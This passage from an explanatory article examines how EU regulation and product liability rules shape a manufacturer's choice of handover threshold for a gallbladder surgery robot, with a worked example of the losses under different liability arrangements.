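The AI Act doesn't set a risk threshold either. It requires manufacturers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, but doesn't define that level for an injury to a bile duct. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, likewise requires manufacturers to set their own criteria. So for now, manufacturers mostly choose the penalties E and D themselves, subject to a regulator's review.

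The required information also wouldn't be enough to work out a threshold. A stated accuracy of 99% may be an average over clear and scarred gallbladders, and it doesn't show whether the robot recognizes the dangerous ones. A stop button satisfies part of Article 14, but it is of little use to a surgeon who notices the mistake only when the scissors are already closing.

### Who pays for an injury

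If the law leaves the threshold to the manufacturer, liability will help determine it. For the 4,000 gallbladder operations in the earlier table, the best threshold was 1.3%, which gave a total loss of 3,300 points. Suppose the manufacturer loses 0.3 points in future sales with each handover, and pays in full for injuries the robot causes but nothing for those a surgeon causes after a handover. The manufacturer's own best threshold is then 0.3%, and the total loss to patients and hospitals rises to 4,100 points.

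If surgeons had to pay for every injury instead, including those the robot caused, the manufacturer would have no financial reason to make the robot hand over any case. The robot would cut in all 4,000 cases, and the total loss would be 8,000 points. If surgeons knew this, they would presumably refuse to use the robot or insist on a stricter setting.

European law is moving towards holding manufacturers liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. An injured patient will generally have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Showing defect and causation may be difficult when a surgeon took over from the system partway through the operation.

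A contract could correct the incentive by making the manufacturer share the losses from handovers as well, including injuries that follow them. If the manufacturer bore all of these losses, its best threshold would return to 1.3%. The surgeon who took over would then have less at stake, and perhaps less reason to look again before cutting.
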